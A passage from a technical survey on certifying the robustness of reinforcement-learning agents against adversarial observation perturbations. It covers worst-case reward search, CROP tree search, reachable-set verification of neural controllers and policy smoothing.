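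WocaR-RL rules out actions in the same way. The rule removes only actions that no allowed perturbation can cause, so $\hat\Gamma(s)$ always contains $\Gamma(s)$.

| Method | Range for "steer" | Largest lower limit | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −2 to 5 | 0.5 | steer, stay |
| Fast-Lin | 1 to 2.75 | 1 | steer |
| CROWN | 1 to 2 | 1 | steer |

Even exact limits on each action's score can leave an impossible action in the set. If two actions score $x + 1$ and $x$, with $x$ between −1 and 3, their ranges overlap from 0 to 3, although the first action always scores 1 higher. Directly bounding the difference between the two scores solves this problem.

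Zhang and colleagues summarise such bounds with the action certification rate, the share of steps in a run at which no allowed perturbation can change the action. If the rate is 100%, an adversary cannot change that run, so its worst-case return equals its ordinary return. Oikarinen and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' regularised DQN at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and found a rate of 1.000 in both Pong and Freeway. Its returns of 21 and 30 are therefore very nearly guaranteed for those runs, although the rates are rounded to three decimals, so up to one step in 2,000 could be uncertified.

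Much less can be inferred about the return from a rate below 100%. One wrong action early in a run can change the rest of the game, so a rate of 99% does not guarantee 99% of the return. A low rate may also be harmless if the choice of action hardly matters at the uncertified steps. An agent that ignored its observations would have a rate of 100%, however badly it played.

The certification rate also depends on how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their regularised DQN with PGD attacks and another with convex relaxations. In Pong, the PGD version kept its full score of 21 under a ten-step attack, but its rate was 0. Either the relaxation was too loose for that network, or the attack missed perturbations that would have changed its actions.

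### Searching every remaining sequence

Oikarinen and colleagues define the absolute worst-case reward as the lowest total reward of any run that uses only actions in $\hat\Gamma$, and they compute it with a depth-first search. In each state, the program computes $\hat\Gamma(s)$, takes one of the actions in it, and repeats this from the next state until the run ends. It then goes back to the most recent state with an untried action and follows that branch to the end. After trying every branch, it reports the lowest total reward it found.

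When both the policy and the environment are deterministic, this total is a lower bound on $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$, because the search includes every run an adversary can force and possibly some it can't. If the sets are exact, the total equals $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$.

The guarantee fails if the environment is random, because trying an action once reveals only one of its outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a crash and a return of −100 half the time, and to a return of 0 otherwise. If it is the only possible action, $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is −50, but a search that happens to sample the good outcome gives 0. A random policy causes a different problem, because the agent sometimes takes an action that doesn't have the highest score, and the rule for $\hat\Gamma$ may have removed that action.

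Even without the two sources of randomness, the number of branches grows exponentially with the horizon. Unlike dynamic programming, the search never merges branches that reach the same state. If loose bounds fail to rule out one impossible action at each of 20 steps where only one action is possible, they multiply the number of sequences by $2^{20}$, or about a million.

### Following one path greedily

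To avoid the exponential search, Oikarinen and colleagues propose the greedy worst-case reward, which follows a single path through the same tree:

1. Set the total reward $R$ to 0 and start in the initial state.
2. Compute the network's score for every action on the unperturbed observation, along with a lower and an upper limit on each score.
3. Form $\hat\Gamma(s)$ by keeping every action whose upper limit reaches the largest lower limit.
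4. Take the action in $\hat\Gamma(s)$ with the lowest unperturbed score. The score is the Q-value for a DQN and the action's probability for an A3C agent.
5. Add the reward to $R$ and move to the next state.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the run ends, then report $R$.

Each step of the run requires one evaluation of the network and one computation of its bounds, however many actions are possible. The total computation is therefore proportional to $T$.

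The method makes the same mistake as an attack guided by ordinary Q-values. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky state, it takes action A and reports 4, while the full search finds the true worst case of 0.

Since the greedy path is one of the paths in the full search, the greedy figure is never below the absolute one, provided both use the same bounds. In the example, it is higher than $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$. It is lower than $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ if the path includes a disastrous action that no perturbation can cause but that the bounds do not rule out. If the bounds were exact, an adversary could force every action on the path, and the figure would be a valid upper bound. With loose bounds, it is only an estimate and is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

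Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on the task of earning the first point in the game Freeway within 80 frames. With $\varepsilon$ equal to 1.0, 1.2 or 1.5 grey levels, the measures agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 grey levels, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes. In the other three, the agent would still score according to the greedy method, but the full search found a sequence of actions that might prevent it.

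This test favours the greedy method. It used a RADIAL agent, and at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ a RADIAL DQN has a certification rate of 99.8% in Freeway. When almost every step has one possible action, the two methods have few branches on which they could differ. The test also checked only whether the agent earned one point in a short stretch of play. Most importantly, both measures used the same sets $\hat\Gamma$, so their agreement doesn't show that either was close to $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$.

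### When the attack and the estimate disagree

On longer runs, the greedy figure can be far below the return under a gradient attack. Each average below is over 20 runs with $\varepsilon = 1/255$.

| Game and agent | No attack | Ten-step PGD | Greedy worst case | Certified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, standard A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | – |
| BankHeist, standard A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | – |
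| RoadRunner, regularised DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| Pong, RADIAL A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 75.5% |

The two DQNs in RoadRunner look equally robust under PGD, but the greedy measure gives one of them the full score and the other zero. The RADIAL DQN's greedy figure is even higher than its ordinary return, which is impossible for a true worst case. The difference is within the sampling error, but the greedy figure is still not a lower bound.

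Loose bounds could explain the whole gap for the standard A3C agent. Oikarinen and colleagues note that verifiers can give loose results for networks without robust training. If the bounds are so wide that $\hat\Gamma(s)$ contains every action in every state, the greedy path takes the agent's least likely action each time. An agent that plays this way can be expected to lose at Pong whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, so a score of −21 would not show the effect of perturbations of one grey level. The standard DQN also has a greedy score of −21 in Pong. That score is correct, because PGD also brings it down to −21, but uninformative bounds would have produced the same number.

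The regularised DQN is a harder case, because its bounds are tight enough to certify 60% of its steps in RoadRunner. Its real worst case may well be far below 44,300, since PA-AD did much more damage than PGD to the same kind of agent in BankHeist at $\varepsilon = 3/255$. In RoadRunner, PGD lowered the regularised agent's score to 20,170 at $3/255$ and 3,350 at $5/255$. But these results are all for larger $\varepsilon$, so they don't establish the worst case at $1/255$. RoadRunner has no negative scores, so $R_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is only certain to lie between 0 and about 44,300.

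The choice of bounds can also favour one agent over another. RADIAL trains the network on interval bounds, which tends to make those bounds tight. A comparison that used interval bounds would therefore make a RADIAL agent look better relative to one trained with a different relaxation.

A tester could find out how much of a gap comes from loose bounds by trying to carry out the greedy path. At each step, the tester would use an attack or a complete verifier to search for an allowed perturbation that causes the listed action. If the search succeeded at every step, the path would be a real attack, and its return would be a valid upper bound on the worst-case return. For the regularised DQN in RoadRunner, this would prove the worst-case return is 0. If a verifier proved that some action was impossible, the tester could remove it from $\hat\Gamma(s)$ and compute the greedy path again.

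### A certified radius for every action

Both measures need a new search for each value of $\varepsilon$. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by computing how large a perturbation must be before it could cause each action. It measures size in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. On an 84-by-84 image, changing every pixel by one grey level has an $\ell_2$ size of $84/255 \approx 0.33$, so its values of $\varepsilon$ are not comparable with the per-pixel limits used above.

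The method applies to an agent that averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s + \Delta, a)\big], \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the values change smoothly with the observation. If all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, a perturbation $\delta$ can change

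$$\eta_a(s) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a) - V_{\min}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}\right)$$

by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. Now suppose a perturbation makes another action overtake the best one. The $\eta$ of the best action can have fallen by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, and that of the other can have risen by at most the same amount. The perturbation must therefore be at least half as large as the gap between them. If $a_1$ is the best action and $a_{k+1}$ is the one ranked $k+1$, this gives the radius

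$$r^k = \tfrac12\big(\eta_{a_1}(s) - \eta_{a_{k+1}}(s)\big).$$

For $\varepsilon$ below $r^k$, the agent can take only one of its $k$ best actions.

For example, let the Q-values lie between 0 and 1, let $\sigma = 0.1$, and let three actions have averages of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The values of $\Phi^{-1}$ at these averages are 0.52, 0 and −0.84, so the second action has a radius of 0.026 and the third 0.068. An adversary limited to 0.02 can't change the agent's action, one limited to 0.05 may be able to cause the second action, and one limited to 0.07 may be able to cause any of the three.

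More noise smooths the values further, but it also shrinks the differences between the actions' values, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the agent and the game. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) derives a radius for smoothed DQNs that doesn't depend on the range of Q-values. In the paper's experiments, this radius is larger than CROP's.

In practice, Wu and colleagues estimate each average from 10,000 noisy copies. To allow for sampling error, they subtract a margin from the best action's average and add it to the others. At the 95% confidence they use, the margin is about 1.2% of the range of Q-values, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.026 to 0.023.

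In Pong, the radius is small when the ball has just started moving towards the opponent, grows while the agent prepares to hit it back, and drops again once the ball has left the screen. The agent's actions are therefore easiest to change when they matter least. This may be why RADIAL agents can keep a greedy score of 21 in Pong even with certification rates well below 100%.

### One search for every perturbation size

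The tree search in CROP, called CROP-LoRE, starts with $\varepsilon = 0$ and adds actions to the search in order of increasing radius. It keeps a priority queue, a list from which it always takes the entry with the smallest radius. Each entry contains a state, an action not yet tried there, the action's radius, and the reward collected on the way to that state.

1. Follow the ordinary run from the start to the horizon. At every state, add the alternative actions to the queue.
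2. Take the entry with the smallest radius from the queue and raise $\varepsilon$ to that radius.
3. Return to the entry's state, take its action and continue the run from there. At each new state, try all actions with radii up to $\varepsilon$ and add the others to the queue.
4. If one of the new runs has a lower return than any before it, record that return as the lower bound from this $\varepsilon$ upwards.
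5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty or $\varepsilon$ reaches a chosen maximum.

In the example with a safe and a risky state, suppose action A has a radius of 0.05 in the start state and the bad action has a radius of 0.08 in the risky state. The ordinary run earns 10, so the certified return is 10 for $\varepsilon$ below 0.05. At 0.05 the search adds A and the certified return drops to 4. At 0.08 it adds the bad action and the certified return drops to 0.

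Nothing can change between consecutive radii in the queue, so the resulting step function covers every perturbation size up to the maximum. A larger $\varepsilon$ only adds branches to the tree, so the search never has to explore the earlier ones again.

Wu and colleagues also shorten the search by storing results for states already explored and pruning branches that cannot lower the minimum. If rewards are never negative, they can drop a branch as soon as its total reaches the lowest return found so far. To make this possible in Pong, they scored a lost ball as zero instead of a negative number, so the certified returns are not comparable with ordinary Pong scores. They suggest that attacks could also help with pruning, since a low return found by an attack would rule out many branches early.

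The certificate requires a deterministic environment that lets the program return to earlier states. The Atari simulator meets both requirements once its random seed is fixed. The certificate covers only one starting state and a fixed number of steps, and it applies to the smoothed agent, which may play worse than the original.

The certificate also holds only with some probability, because every radius is estimated from random samples. If each radius has a failure probability of $\alpha$ and the search explores $N$ states that an adversary could attack, Wu and colleagues put the overall confidence at $(1-\alpha)^N$. With their value of $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 60% for 10 states but only 0.6% for 100. They argue that $N$ is usually small because attackers can often perturb only a few steps. That argument doesn't fit their definition of the certificate, which assumes an adversary that may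 perturb every step. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0005 raises the confidence for 100 states to 95% and widens the sampling margin only from 1.2% to 1.9% of the range of Q-values.

### What the tree search achieved

Wu and colleagues ran the search for 200 steps in Pong and Freeway. They stopped after 10 steps in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a motorway driving simulator. Both environments give rewards at nearly every step, so returns differ between branches and pruning helps less.

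The computation took from a few hours to five days, depending on the agent and the amount of noise. Smoothing a single state took 2 to 9 seconds, so five days is enough time to smooth 48,000 to 216,000 states, or 240 to 1,080 full runs of 200 steps. The method is therefore feasible only if most actions stay locked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its running time is exponential in the worst case and that it doesn't suit long horizons or large sets of actions.

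In Freeway, the RADIAL agent had the strongest certificates, followed by the regularised DQN. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the search guaranteed the RADIAL agent a return of 2 with $\sigma = 0.75$, but only 1 with $\sigma = 1.0$. For very small perturbations, less noise gave higher guaranteed returns. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the regularised DQN had a guaranteed return of 3 with $\sigma = 0.005$, but only 1 with much more noise. In Pong, the search guaranteed a return above zero only for small perturbations and small amounts of noise.

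The certificates were often tight. In Freeway and CartPole, the guaranteed return equalled the return under a PGD attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so that return is the worst case for those agents, starting states and horizons. In the driving simulator, there was a clear gap between the two returns for some agents at high noise levels. Some agents with the same return under PGD had very different certificates, so the attack alone would not have distinguished them.

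More recent certificates for returns use random noise instead of a tree search. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have larger certified radii and bounds their return under perturbations that share a total budget over the run. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) also assumes a total budget, and extends the guarantee from the average return to a measure that penalises variation between runs.

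## Bounding the set of reachable states step by step

Tree search suits agents with few actions, but a steering angle or a motor torque can take infinitely many values, too many to try branch by branch. A certification method can instead track all the possible states at once. It starts from the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the adversary could produce one step later, and repeats this up to the horizon. If none of these forward reachable sets touches the unsafe region, no allowed perturbations can cause an accident within that horizon.

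Suppose $X_t$ contains every possible state at step $t$. The next set takes four operations:

1. Enlarge $X_t$ by $\varepsilon$ in every direction to cover every observation the agent may receive.
2. Bound the network's output over these observations, for example with interval bound propagation. This gives a set of actions $U_t$.
3. Compute a set $X_{t+1}$ that contains every state the environment can reach from a state in $X_t$ with an action in $U_t$.
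4. Stop without a proof if $X_{t+1}$ overlaps the unsafe region. Otherwise continue from $X_{t+1}$.

With one set per step, a run of $T$ steps needs $T$ bounds on the network and $T$ on the environment. For physical systems, the tools also enclose the motion between steps, because checking only at each step could miss a car hitting a wall in between.

The sets cover reactive adversaries too, since they contain every outcome whatever the adversary knows. If the environment is deterministic, they also give a lower bound on the worst-case return:

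$$R_{\mathrm{wc}} \ge \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ \min_{x \in X_t,\ a \in U_t} r(x,a).$$

This bound may be pessimistic even when the sets are exact, because the worst states at different steps may not lie on the same trajectory.

### How the error builds up

Let $x_t$ be a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with positive values to the right. At each step the controller corrects half of the distance it observes:

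$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5\,(x_t + \delta_t), \qquad |\delta_t| \le 0.1, \qquad x_0 \in [-1, 1].$$

This simplifies to $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - 0.5\delta_t$. If the car is within $r$ metres of the centre, it is within $0.5r + 0.05$ metres one step later. After ten steps it is within about 0.101 metres.

We now apply the four operations with intervals. The first observation lies between −1.1 and 1.1, so the correction lies between −0.55 and 0.55. Adding this to a position between −1 and 1 gives a range from −1.55 to 1.55. To reach 1.55, the car would have to be 1 metre to the right and steer another 0.55 metres to the right. But at that position it observes at least 0.9, so it steers at least 0.45 metres back to the left. The radius grows to $1.5r + 0.05$ instead of shrinking because the calculation doesn't track how the action depends on the state.

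| Step | True radius | Radius with the action treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 2.375 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 63.3 |

If there were a wall 2 metres from the centre, the proof would fail at the second step, even though the car never comes near the wall.

A controller that acts more often can make this worse. If the car corrects a quarter of the observed distance twice as often, the true radius after the same time is 0.103, but the computed radius rises from 63 to 95. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes this conflict in real systems, where faster control usually performs better but earlier studies could verify it only over a smaller region, because the error accumulates at every step.

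### Splitting the sets

One remedy is to divide the starting set into small pieces and follow each separately. In the example, ten pieces reduce the computed radius after ten steps from 63 to 11.4, and 100 pieces reduce it to 6.2. However many pieces we use, the radius stays above 5.67, because each perturbation adds new uncertainty after the split and the calculation multiplies that uncertainty by 1.5 at every later step.

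Splitting again at each step would help, but the number of pieces could then grow exponentially with the horizon. A fixed grid avoids that growth. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the state space into cells, compute which cells the system can reach from each cell in one step, and follow these links until no new cells appear. The result holds for runs of any length, and the number of cells limits the computation. However, the grid adds some error whenever a reachable set covers only part of a cell, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

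The test system is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. Its state has only two variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading. A second neural network generates an 8-by-16-pixel image from these two variables and two others that represent changes in the surroundings. This keeps the analysis low-dimensional even though the controller takes 128 pixels as input, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce.

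If the controller chooses from a short list of commands, a tool can pair each set of states with the command in force there. Clavière and colleagues do this for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which choose one of five turn rates every second. If the networks could command either a left or a right turn from a box of positions, that box becomes two entries, one for each command. This preserves much of the dependence between state and action, but 20 steps with five possible commands could produce $5^{20}$, or about $10^{14}$, entries. The number stays manageable only if most boxes lead to a single command.

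### Keeping the link between state and action

Another remedy is to store each state as a formula instead of a range. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. In the example, the position after one step is $0.5x_0$ plus a remainder between −0.05 and 0.05. The action is also a formula in $x_0$, so adding it to the position cancels half of $x_0$.

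*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) carries Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. For a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, it fits a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve that never falls below the ReLU and is furthest from it at zero. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the largest gap is 0.75 for a straight line and 0.32 for a polynomial of degree four. *POLAR-Express* then lowers the curve by half the largest gap and widens the remainder interval by the same amount on each side.

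The remainders are still intervals, so they can also lose dependence. In the lane example, the polynomial part correctly shrinks to $x_0/1024$ after ten steps, but with ordinary interval arithmetic the remainder grows to 5.67, the same limit as with infinitely many pieces. Symbolic remainders prevent this by storing each interval together with the linear operations applied to it and computing a range only at the end.

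For example, suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees and then replaces the result with the smallest upright square that contains it. The square becomes $\sqrt2$ times as wide at each step, and 32 times as wide after ten. Combining the ten rotations first gives a turn of 450 degrees, which maps the original square onto itself. POLAR-Express uses symbolic remainders within the network, which makes its running time quadratic rather than linear in the number of layers.

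Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, turned the network itself into a kind of physical system. Their method applies to networks whose neurons use the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ instead of a ReLU. If $g(\tau) = \sigma(z\tau)$, then

$$\frac{dg}{d\tau} = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = \tfrac12, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z).$$

Solving this equation for one unit of artificial time therefore computes the neuron's output. A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons becomes a hybrid system, which has $2N$ variables and switches between $L+1$ sets of differential equations, called modes. Existing programs for hybrid systems can then analyse the controller and the environment together. In tests, the running time grew linearly with the number of layers. An alternative based on mixed-integer programming was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially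 with depth.

A tool can also bound several steps at once, as Akinwande and colleagues do with their unrolled graph. In the lane example, the whole run is one linear function of the starting position and the ten perturbations, and bounding it directly gives the exact radius of 0.101. If the tool traces every layer back to the input, so that its work is quadratic in the number of layers, bounding blocks of $k$ steps takes about $k$ times as long in total as bounding each step separately. The total time is then linear in the horizon for a fixed $k$, but quadratic if one block covers the whole run.

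Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other methods. One was Verisig 2.0, a later version of Verisig that also uses Taylor models. Another combined the verifier α,β-CROWN with a program for the physical motion, which receives only the range of the network's output.

| System | Network inputs | Steps | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | Output ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a steep hill | 2 | 150 | 3.1 s | 70 s | no proof, 450 s |
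| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 2.8 s | 1,980 s | no proof, 1,806 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 120 | 45.5 s | no proof, 3,331 s | no proof, 3,120 s |

The method based on output ranges proved none of the properties in the comparison, although the tool it uses, α,β-CROWN, is excellent at single-step questions. Tight bounds on the network's output are not enough if the next calculation leaves out how that output depends on the state. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, POLAR-Express took 529 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 ran for almost five hours and failed during the first step.

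### What the tools can verify in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such tools on shared problems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
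| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof for the full starting set |
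| CartPole | 4 | 500 | no proof for the full starting set |

CROWN-Reach builds on α,β-CROWN but combines linear bounds on the controller with Taylor models of the motion, so it keeps the link that the combined method in the earlier comparison lost. It also splits the starting set into pieces (1,024 for the quadrotor). JuliaReach, another of the four tools, could verify the quadrotor only from a starting set with sides a hundredth as long.

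The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to difficulty. CartPole has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency loosens the bounds. CORA succeeded after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The docking problem is difficult because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on position. POLAR-Express verified a version of this problem in 2023 with a starting region 2 metres wide and a single starting velocity, whereas the 2026 version has a region 36 metres wide and a range of velocities.

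The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces to verify the standard navigation controller but 25 for the robust one, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Some of the proofs cover a slightly different problem from the one in the benchmark. The tool immrax models the controller as acting continuously, and in a pendulum problem it found a violation where three other tools proved the property for a controller that acts at intervals. The VerticalCAS benchmark uses the pilot-advisory system for which Akintunde and colleagues checked every sequence of accelerations, but the benchmarked tools considered only fixed rules for the pilot, such as greedily choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, which may not be the worst case.

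The program that computes the sets can also contain errors. In 2023, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the sets CORA computed for their quadrotor did not contain all the simulated runs, so those sets could not have supported a valid certificate.

Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become faster. Its time on the double pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers are still small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

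The uncertainty in these benchmarks lies mostly in the starting state, and none of them lets an adversary perturb the observation at every step. The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance to the motion, but JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover a disturbance that changes over time. To certify robustness against observation attacks, the tools would have to add new uncertainty to the network's input at each step.

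### Perturbations at every step, without a time limit

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, studied an adversary that perturbs every observation forever. They looked for one set of states that the system can never leave, instead of computing a new set for each step.

The method guesses a bound $\bar y$ on the size of the observations. A network verifier then computes a bound $\bar u(\bar y)$ on the actions the controller can take in response. Let $G_w$ and $G_u$ be the largest total effects that perturbations and actions of size 1 can have on later observations. For a system that starts at rest and has an exact linear model, the guess is valid forever if

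$$G_w\,\varepsilon + G_u\,\bar u(\bar y) \le \bar y.$$

As long as the observations have stayed within $\bar y$, the actions have stayed within $\bar u(\bar y)$, so the next observation must also be within $\bar y$. If the inequality fails, the program increases the guess and checks again, up to 200 times. The amount of computation does not depend on the horizon.

This argument also treats actions as independent of the state, which would make it useless for a system that needs the controller to stay stable. Wang, Weng and Daniel therefore separate a linear approximation of the controller from the rest of its output, combine that approximation with the physical system, and treat only the rest as independent. In the lane example, the controller is exactly linear, so nothing is left over. A perturbation's effects on the position add up to at most $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ times its size,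 so a car that starts in the centre never strays more than 0.1 metres from it.

One test of the method used a pole balanced on a cart and a network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. The adversary could perturb only the reading of the pole's angle. In a linear model of the system, perturbations of up to 0.074 degrees could never tilt the pole by more than 0.70 degrees. A standard method from control theory could handle perturbations of only 0.014 degrees.

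The attack pushes the reading up or down at each step so that the effects add up at one chosen moment. With perturbations of 0.07 degrees over 2,500 steps, it tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees, while a million steps of random perturbations never tilted it by more than 0.073 degrees. The worst tilt for this perturbation size is therefore between 0.44 and 0.70 degrees, and random testing would have underestimated it by a factor of at least six.

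The method can also handle nonlinear motion if a linear model comes with a bound on its error. Wang, Weng and Daniel learned such a model from 100 short simulations and estimated its error by refitting it to resampled data. The certificate was almost as strong as with the true linear model, but it depends on the estimated error bound being large enough, which resampling makes likely but not certain.

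### A special case that takes polynomial time

For nonlinear motion, exact reachability is undecidable in general. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, identified a case in which a single step takes only polynomial time. The environment must be linear, with $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, and each output of the controller must have the form

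$$\mu(x) = \max_{j \le M}\ \min_{i \in S_j}\ \ell_i(x),$$

where $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ are linear functions of the state (plus constants) and each $S_j$ is a selection of them. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but a small network may need a huge number of linear functions.

The controller can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. With $N = 32$ linear functions, there are 496 pairs and therefore 496 such boundaries. If the state has two variables, these boundaries divide the plane into at most 123,257 regions, and the controller is linear within each. Linear programs then find the smallest box containing every state reachable in one step.

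As in the easy single-step cases, the number of inputs, here the $n$ state variables, must stay fixed. The time to compute the box grows with $N$ at least as fast as $N^{2n+3}$, so doubling $N$ multiplies the time by at least 128 for two state variables and by about 134 million for 12. With 12 variables, the 496 boundaries could create about $4 \times 10^{23}$ regions.

The theorem assumes that the controller sees the true state, but the same argument works when its observations are perturbed. The regions then divide the possible observations instead of the states, and each linear program has $n$ additional variables to represent the perturbation.

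The polynomial bound also covers only one step. The exact reachable set can have as many pieces as there are regions, and each piece can split again at the next step, so the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the horizon. Replacing the pieces with one box after each step keeps the number of set computations linear in $T$, but the box includes unreachable states, and this error builds up as before.

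Ferlez and Shoukry tested a practical version that splits the current set only where the controller's output varies too much. They ran it for three steps on 40 controllers, each with two state variables, and it finished every time. NNV, a general-purpose tool, finished only 11 of them within four days each. On the largest problem that both completed, their specialised method took 25 seconds and NNV took about 39 hours.

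## Guarantees from adding random noise to observations

In randomised smoothing, the agent adds fresh random noise to each observation before choosing an action. A tester samples many complete runs of this noisy agent, and a statistical argument then bounds how far any adversary could shift the results. Tree search and reachable sets have to trace what the network does with every observation an adversary might cause, whereas smoothing needs only the network's outputs on the sampled runs, so it doesn't have to solve the NP-hard single-step problem. Sampling $m$ runs takes $mT$ passes through the network, so the computation grows only linearly with the horizon $T$.

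### A bound for the whole run

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved the central result. Their agent adds a separate random number to every part of the observation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversary has a total budget $B$ for the run, which it can divide among the steps as it likes:

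$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

Suppose the noisy agent's return reaches some level $c$ with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches $c$ with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is at most $z$.

If each step's perturbation is limited to size $\varepsilon$ instead, the total size over $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt T$, so we can use that as the budget. The table shows the result for $p = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

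| Steps | Total budget $B$ | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 900 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The per-step limit is the same in every row, but the guarantee almost disappears as the run gets longer. Keeping the guarantee at 0.91 for 1,600 steps would require four times as much noise, and the agent would still have to succeed 99% of the time with that much noise. If the total perturbation budget is fixed instead, the length of the run has no direct effect on the guarantee.

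The per-pixel limits used in the Atari experiments are far too large for this method. Changing every pixel by one grey level has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.33 per image, which gives a total $\ell_2$ size of 3.3 over 100 frames. To guarantee 0.91 against that budget, $\sigma$ would have to be 3.3, although brightness only ranges from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found three robustly trained Freeway agents whose scores didn't drop even at $\sigma = 4$, but those agents averaged over thousands of noisy copies of each image, whereas here the agent acts on a single noisy copy.

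### Why reactive adversaries need a new proof

Suppose the adversary fixes its perturbations before the run. We can write all the noise in the run as a single list of numbers, with 705,600 entries for 100 Atari images. Without an attack, this list follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The attack moves the centre by a distance of at most $B$.

The good noise lists, those that lead to a return of at least $c$, have total probability $p$. The tester doesn't know which lists are good, so the bound has to hold for the worst possible arrangement. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, the worst arrangement has a flat boundary between good and bad lists, at right angles to the shift, and the shift moves the centre towards the bad side. Only the centre's distance to the boundary matters, so the number of dimensions doesn't affect the bound. For $p = 0.99$ and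 $\sigma = 0.2$, the boundary is $0.2 \times 2.326 = 0.465$ from the original centre. A shift of 0.4 leaves a distance of 0.065, about a third of a standard deviation, which gives the probability of 0.63 in the table.

This argument fails if the adversary can react to what the agent does. Suppose a car steers left when its first noisy reading is high and right when it is low. By watching the car turn, the adversary learns something about the first noise value. It can then push the second reading up if the car turned left and down if it turned right. The noisy readings no longer follow a shifted normal distribution, because the shift in the second reading depends on the noise in the first.

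Kumar, Levine and Feizi reduce this case to the simpler one:

1. Replace any adversary that acts randomly with a deterministic one that does at least as much harm. This is always possible, because some outcome of its random choices must be at least as harmful as the average.
2. If the adversary has any budget left at the last step, enlarge its last perturbation until it has spent everything. This cannot raise the worst-case probability.
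3. Fix everything that happened before one of the last perturbations. The remaining budget is then a known number. With normal noise, the worst-case probability depends only on the size of the remaining shift and not on its direction, so the adversary can spend the rest of its budget at once.
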